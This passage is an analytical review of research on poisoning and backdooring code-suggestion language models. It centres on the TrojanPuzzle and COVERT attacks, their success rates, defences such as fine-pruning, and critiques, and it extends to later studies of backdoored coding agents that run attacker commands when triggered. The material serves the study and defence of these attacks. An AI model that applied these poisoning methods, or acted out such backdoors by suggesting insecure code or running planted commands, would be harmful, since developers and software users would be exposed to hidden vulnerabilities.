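Speech recognition has moved towards end-to-end systems with far more training data. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, compared with about 23 hours in the Speech Commands test. Poisoning 0.14% of Whisper's data would mean altering about 950 hours. An attacker might need much less or much more, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning a given percentage of an image collection can vary greatly with the collection's size. The only evidence that VenoMave works on end-to-end systems is its four successes out of 11 against a recogniser that knew 35 words.

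## What did his study of code-suggestion models show, and has it held up?

Code-suggestion models learn from public code. In TrojanPuzzle, Aghakhani and colleagues asked whether an attacker could exploit this to make a model suggest insecure code.

### The scenario and the earlier attack

Aghakhani and his colleagues imagined a developer who fine-tunes an existing language model on files from public repositories. The attacker can add some files to this collection but doesn't need to know how the model is built. Later, a programmer working on a common task asks for a suggestion, and the model suggests insecure code. For the attack to succeed, the programmer must accept the suggestion without much thought and release the software. To support this last step, they cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote more vulnerabilities than people without one.

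Unlike most of Aghakhani's earlier attacks, this one is a backdoor, and it could affect anyone doing the kind of programming task that triggers it. An attacker could also use it for purposes other than introducing vulnerabilities. A cloud company, for instance, might want the model to recommend its own software libraries over a rival's.

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues had already poisoned two older code-completion systems, in one case leading them to recommend a weak encryption setting. Their poisoned files contained the insecure code openly, so static analysis could detect it. When Aghakhani's team recreated the attack for one type of vulnerability, a single existing rule in the scanning tool Semgrep found every poisoned file.

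The team called this earlier attack SIMPLE and compared it with two of their own. They designed COVERT to escape static analysis, and TrojanPuzzle to also escape searches for known insecure text. Their main finding was that a model can learn to suggest insecure code from training data that passes common filters.

### The experiments

The team attacked two of Salesforce's publicly released CodeGen models, one with 350 million parameters and the other with 2.7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned.

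They tested four types of vulnerability:

- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a website visitor's browser
- path traversal, which exposes files outside the folder a program is supposed to use
- unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads untrusted data that can make it carry out commands
- SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query.

For each type, they took 40 real programs kept out of the training data and cut each one off just before a line of secure code. The model then suggested continuations. An attack succeeded on a program if at least one of the first ten suggestions contained the insecure code the attacker wanted.

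This measure produces much higher percentages than counting individual suggestions. If each suggestion had an independent 5% chance of being insecure, the chance that at least one of ten was insecure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, the insecure suggestions cluster in certain programs. In one test in Aghakhani's dissertation, 18 of 40 programs (45%) had at least one insecure suggestion, but only 91 of the 400 suggestions (about 23%) were insecure. The published figures also use whichever of three randomness settings gave the attack its best result.

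The table shows the success rates, averaged over the four vulnerability types and over three passes through the training data.

| Attack | 350M model, 0.2% poisoned | 350M model, 0.1% poisoned | 2.7B model, 0.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 20.00% | 18.54% |

COVERT did almost exactly as well as SIMPLE, so an attacker could evade static analysis with almost no loss of effectiveness. TrojanPuzzle was about half as successful. With 50 suggestions per program instead of ten, its success rate on the smaller model rose to 38.54%, compared with 56.88% for SIMPLE.

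Poisoning doesn't account for all of these failures. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model gave at least one insecure suggestion in ten for 12.5% of the path-traversal programs and 2.5% of the SQL-injection programs. It gave none for the other two types, so the average was 3.75%. That is small compared with COVERT's 41.25%, but nearly a fifth of TrojanPuzzle's rate.

Cross-site scripting was the hardest vulnerability to teach the model. The insecure code that the team wanted it to suggest occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, compared with 504 times for path traversal, where the attacks did much better. They suspect that the model's earlier training data had rarely included the cross-site scripting code, so the poisoned data had to change the model more. If they are right, these attacks work partly by reinforcing insecure patterns that a model has already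 learned from public code.

The team halved the poisoned share by doubling the number of files while keeping the same 160 poisoned ones. Success fell by about six points for SIMPLE and COVERT and hardly at all for TrojanPuzzle. For path traversal, they also tried 240,000 files, and TrojanPuzzle's best result stayed at 55%. They argue that diluting the poison offers little protection because large language models are known to memorize rare examples.

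Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the attacks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the poisoned 350M models did about as well as the original model. After three passes, a model fine-tuned on clean files did somewhat better, solving 17.68% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 14.63%, but a developer with only the poisoned model could not have made that comparison.

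### What changed between the dissertation and the published paper

The dissertation's introduction to the study makes TrojanPuzzle look as effective as SIMPLE, the attack that hid nothing. It gives success rates of 45% for both and 40% for COVERT. Those figures cover only one vulnerability type, unsafe deserialization, after the second pass at one randomness setting. On cross-site scripting, TrojanPuzzle succeeded on only two of 40 programs after the third pass at the same setting.

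The dissertation's full tables allow a fairer comparison. SIMPLE averaged about 46%, and COVERT and TrojanPuzzle about 32% each, across three vulnerability types and three passes, using the best randomness setting each time. TrojanPuzzle trailed SIMPLE in both versions, while COVERT improved and matched SIMPLE in the published paper.

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the team redesigned the test. In the dissertation, the model was supposed to misbehave only when the victim's program contained an added trigger phrase, and Aghakhani assumed that the attacker could get it there. The published attacks rely on features that real programs of the relevant kind often have, which makes the test more realistic. The team also added SQL injection as a fourth vulnerability type.

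Aghakhani also wrote in the dissertation that all three attacks worked better on the larger model. He had tested this only on path traversal, where TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 40% of programs with the larger model and 27.5% with the smaller one after the second pass. But after the first pass, COVERT had succeeded on 15 programs with the larger model and 17 with the smaller. Across all four vulnerability types, the published average success rates are higher for the smaller model. The differences are modest, under two percentage points for TrojanPuzzle, and two models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

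### Defences

A developer can try to remove poisoned files before training. Static analysis works against SIMPLE, and a plain text search works against all three attacks if the developer knows what the attacker is trying to insert, which is usually not the case. A filter for near-duplicate files could also have caught the poison in these experiments, though the team expects attackers to adapt. Schuster and colleagues had tried two methods that look for unusual activity inside the model, but both flagged too many clean files.

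Another option is to repair the model afterwards by *fine-pruning*, which removes the artificial neurons that are least active on clean data, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor, and then trains the model further on clean data. Aghakhani and colleagues tried it for path traversal on the smaller model, with 10,000 clean files. After they removed 4% of the neurons examined and trained for ten more passes, the success rate fell from 80% to 55% for SIMPLE, from 77.5% to 52.5% for COVERT and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle. The share of HumanEval problems that the models solved within 50 attempts fell from about 14.5% to 13.2%.

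It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the pruning. In a separate test, the team continued the original training for ten passes with the poisoned files still included, and TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from just over half to 17.5%. The drop surprised them because they had expected more training to strengthen the attack, as it had with image classifiers.

Fine-pruning also depends on the developer having clean data. When the team put ten poisoned files among the 10,000 used for the repair, three passes did not reduce any of the attacks. Ten passes still brought TrojanPuzzle down to 25%, the same as with clean data, but left SIMPLE and COVERT 10 and 15 points higher, respectively, than with clean data.

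The team advises practitioners to choose training code more carefully, check comments and other non-code text as well as the code, and test a model's suggestions before they reach programmers.

### Objections

The reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called TrojanPuzzle a valuable step towards more practical attacks, but noted that the attack doesn't work for every vulnerability, because the victim's program has to contain certain text, and that its success rate is limited. The paper prints these concerns with a reply in which Aghakhani and colleagues conceded both points. The reviewers had also asked for an example involving improper input validation, in which a program fails to check the data it receives. The team said they couldn't provide one because they had found no suitable real-world code.

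Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, also consider TrojanPuzzle hard to trigger. The difficulty varies by vulnerability. The text needed to trigger the attack appeared in 87.5% to 98% of the relevant files for three of the four vulnerability types, but in only 37% for SQL injection.

Yan and colleagues make two further criticisms, which also apply to COVERT. One is that developers may strip comments from the training data, which would remove the poison. This is easy to do and would stop both attacks as the team tested them. But comments help a model connect a description in English with the code that carries it out, an ability HumanEval measures, and programmers often use comments to tell a model what they want. A company that only wants to complete half-written lines could probably do without comments more easily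 than one building a general assistant.

The other criticism is that the attacks hide insecure code only during training. When the poisoned model suggests the code, it is visible, and static analysis can flag it. This is probably the most damaging objection for the four vulnerabilities in the study, since many programmers could run such a check automatically. Aghakhani and colleagues had left checks of finished code out of their defences, arguing that static analysis would not detect a model that promotes one company's libraries. That is true, but all their experiments were about insecure code, and they also advise testing suggestions. They never measured how many of the insecure suggestions such a test would catch.

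Later accounts don't always make these limits clear. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes both attacks as "highly effective", which is reasonable for COVERT but too favorable for TrojanPuzzle.

### Larger models and coding agents

A further objection is that the CodeGen models are small and old. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) attacked three newer models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the 32-billion-parameter model produced code with improper input validation in 95% of cases, the weakness that reviewers had asked Aghakhani's team about. Tran and colleagues also report that their attack withstood static analysis of the finished code, so checking suggestions is not a complete defence either. However, their attacker fine-tunes the whole model and then publishes it for others to download.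 Their results therefore show that larger models can learn such behaviour, but not that a few files in someone else's training data would be enough to teach it.

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The attack was meant to make each model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning experiments with a different backdoor, raising the number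 of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

Aghakhani's team had seen the same pattern on a much smaller scale when they doubled and tripled the number of clean files. Their result now looks like early evidence of a more general rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. This makes poisoning more worrying, because an attacker doesn't have to add poisoned examples in proportion to the growth of training collections.

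Anthropic cautions in its own post on the study, though, that the result may not hold for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. It stresses that the study's backdoors were simple and the behaviour low-stakes. The personal blog Birchtree quotes this caveat in *LLMs can be poisoned*, replying to people who were sharing the study on social media as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data could weaken a backdoor, and they didn't test whether theirs would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

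Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three models from scratch, then trained each on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When requests contained a trigger that could occur naturally, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Unlike in the published TrojanPuzzle results, larger models were clearly more vulnerable. The consequences are also more serious, because an agent can run a harmful command without waiting for a programmer to accept a suggestion.

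The attack needed far more poison than the 250 documents of the earlier study. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the training text is about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500 in a test with a weaker trigger, the largest model's rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. This fits Anthropic's caveat that more complex behaviour may be harder to implant.

Attackers may also be able to poison models without using public code. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes poisoning an agent through the environment where its developers record training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines models that learn from users' ratings. Malicious ratings led one model to prefer the insecure version of a program in 53% of two-way choices. Guessing would give about 50%, so the result shows a loss of caution more than a strong preference for insecure code.

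This evidence doesn't settle whether an attack like TrojanPuzzle would work on a current coding agent. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that always produces the same command, whereas a poisoned coding agent might write subtle vulnerabilities to suit each project it edits. They cite TrojanPuzzle when they raise this possibility, but leave open whether such behaviour would survive later training as well as a memorized command does.
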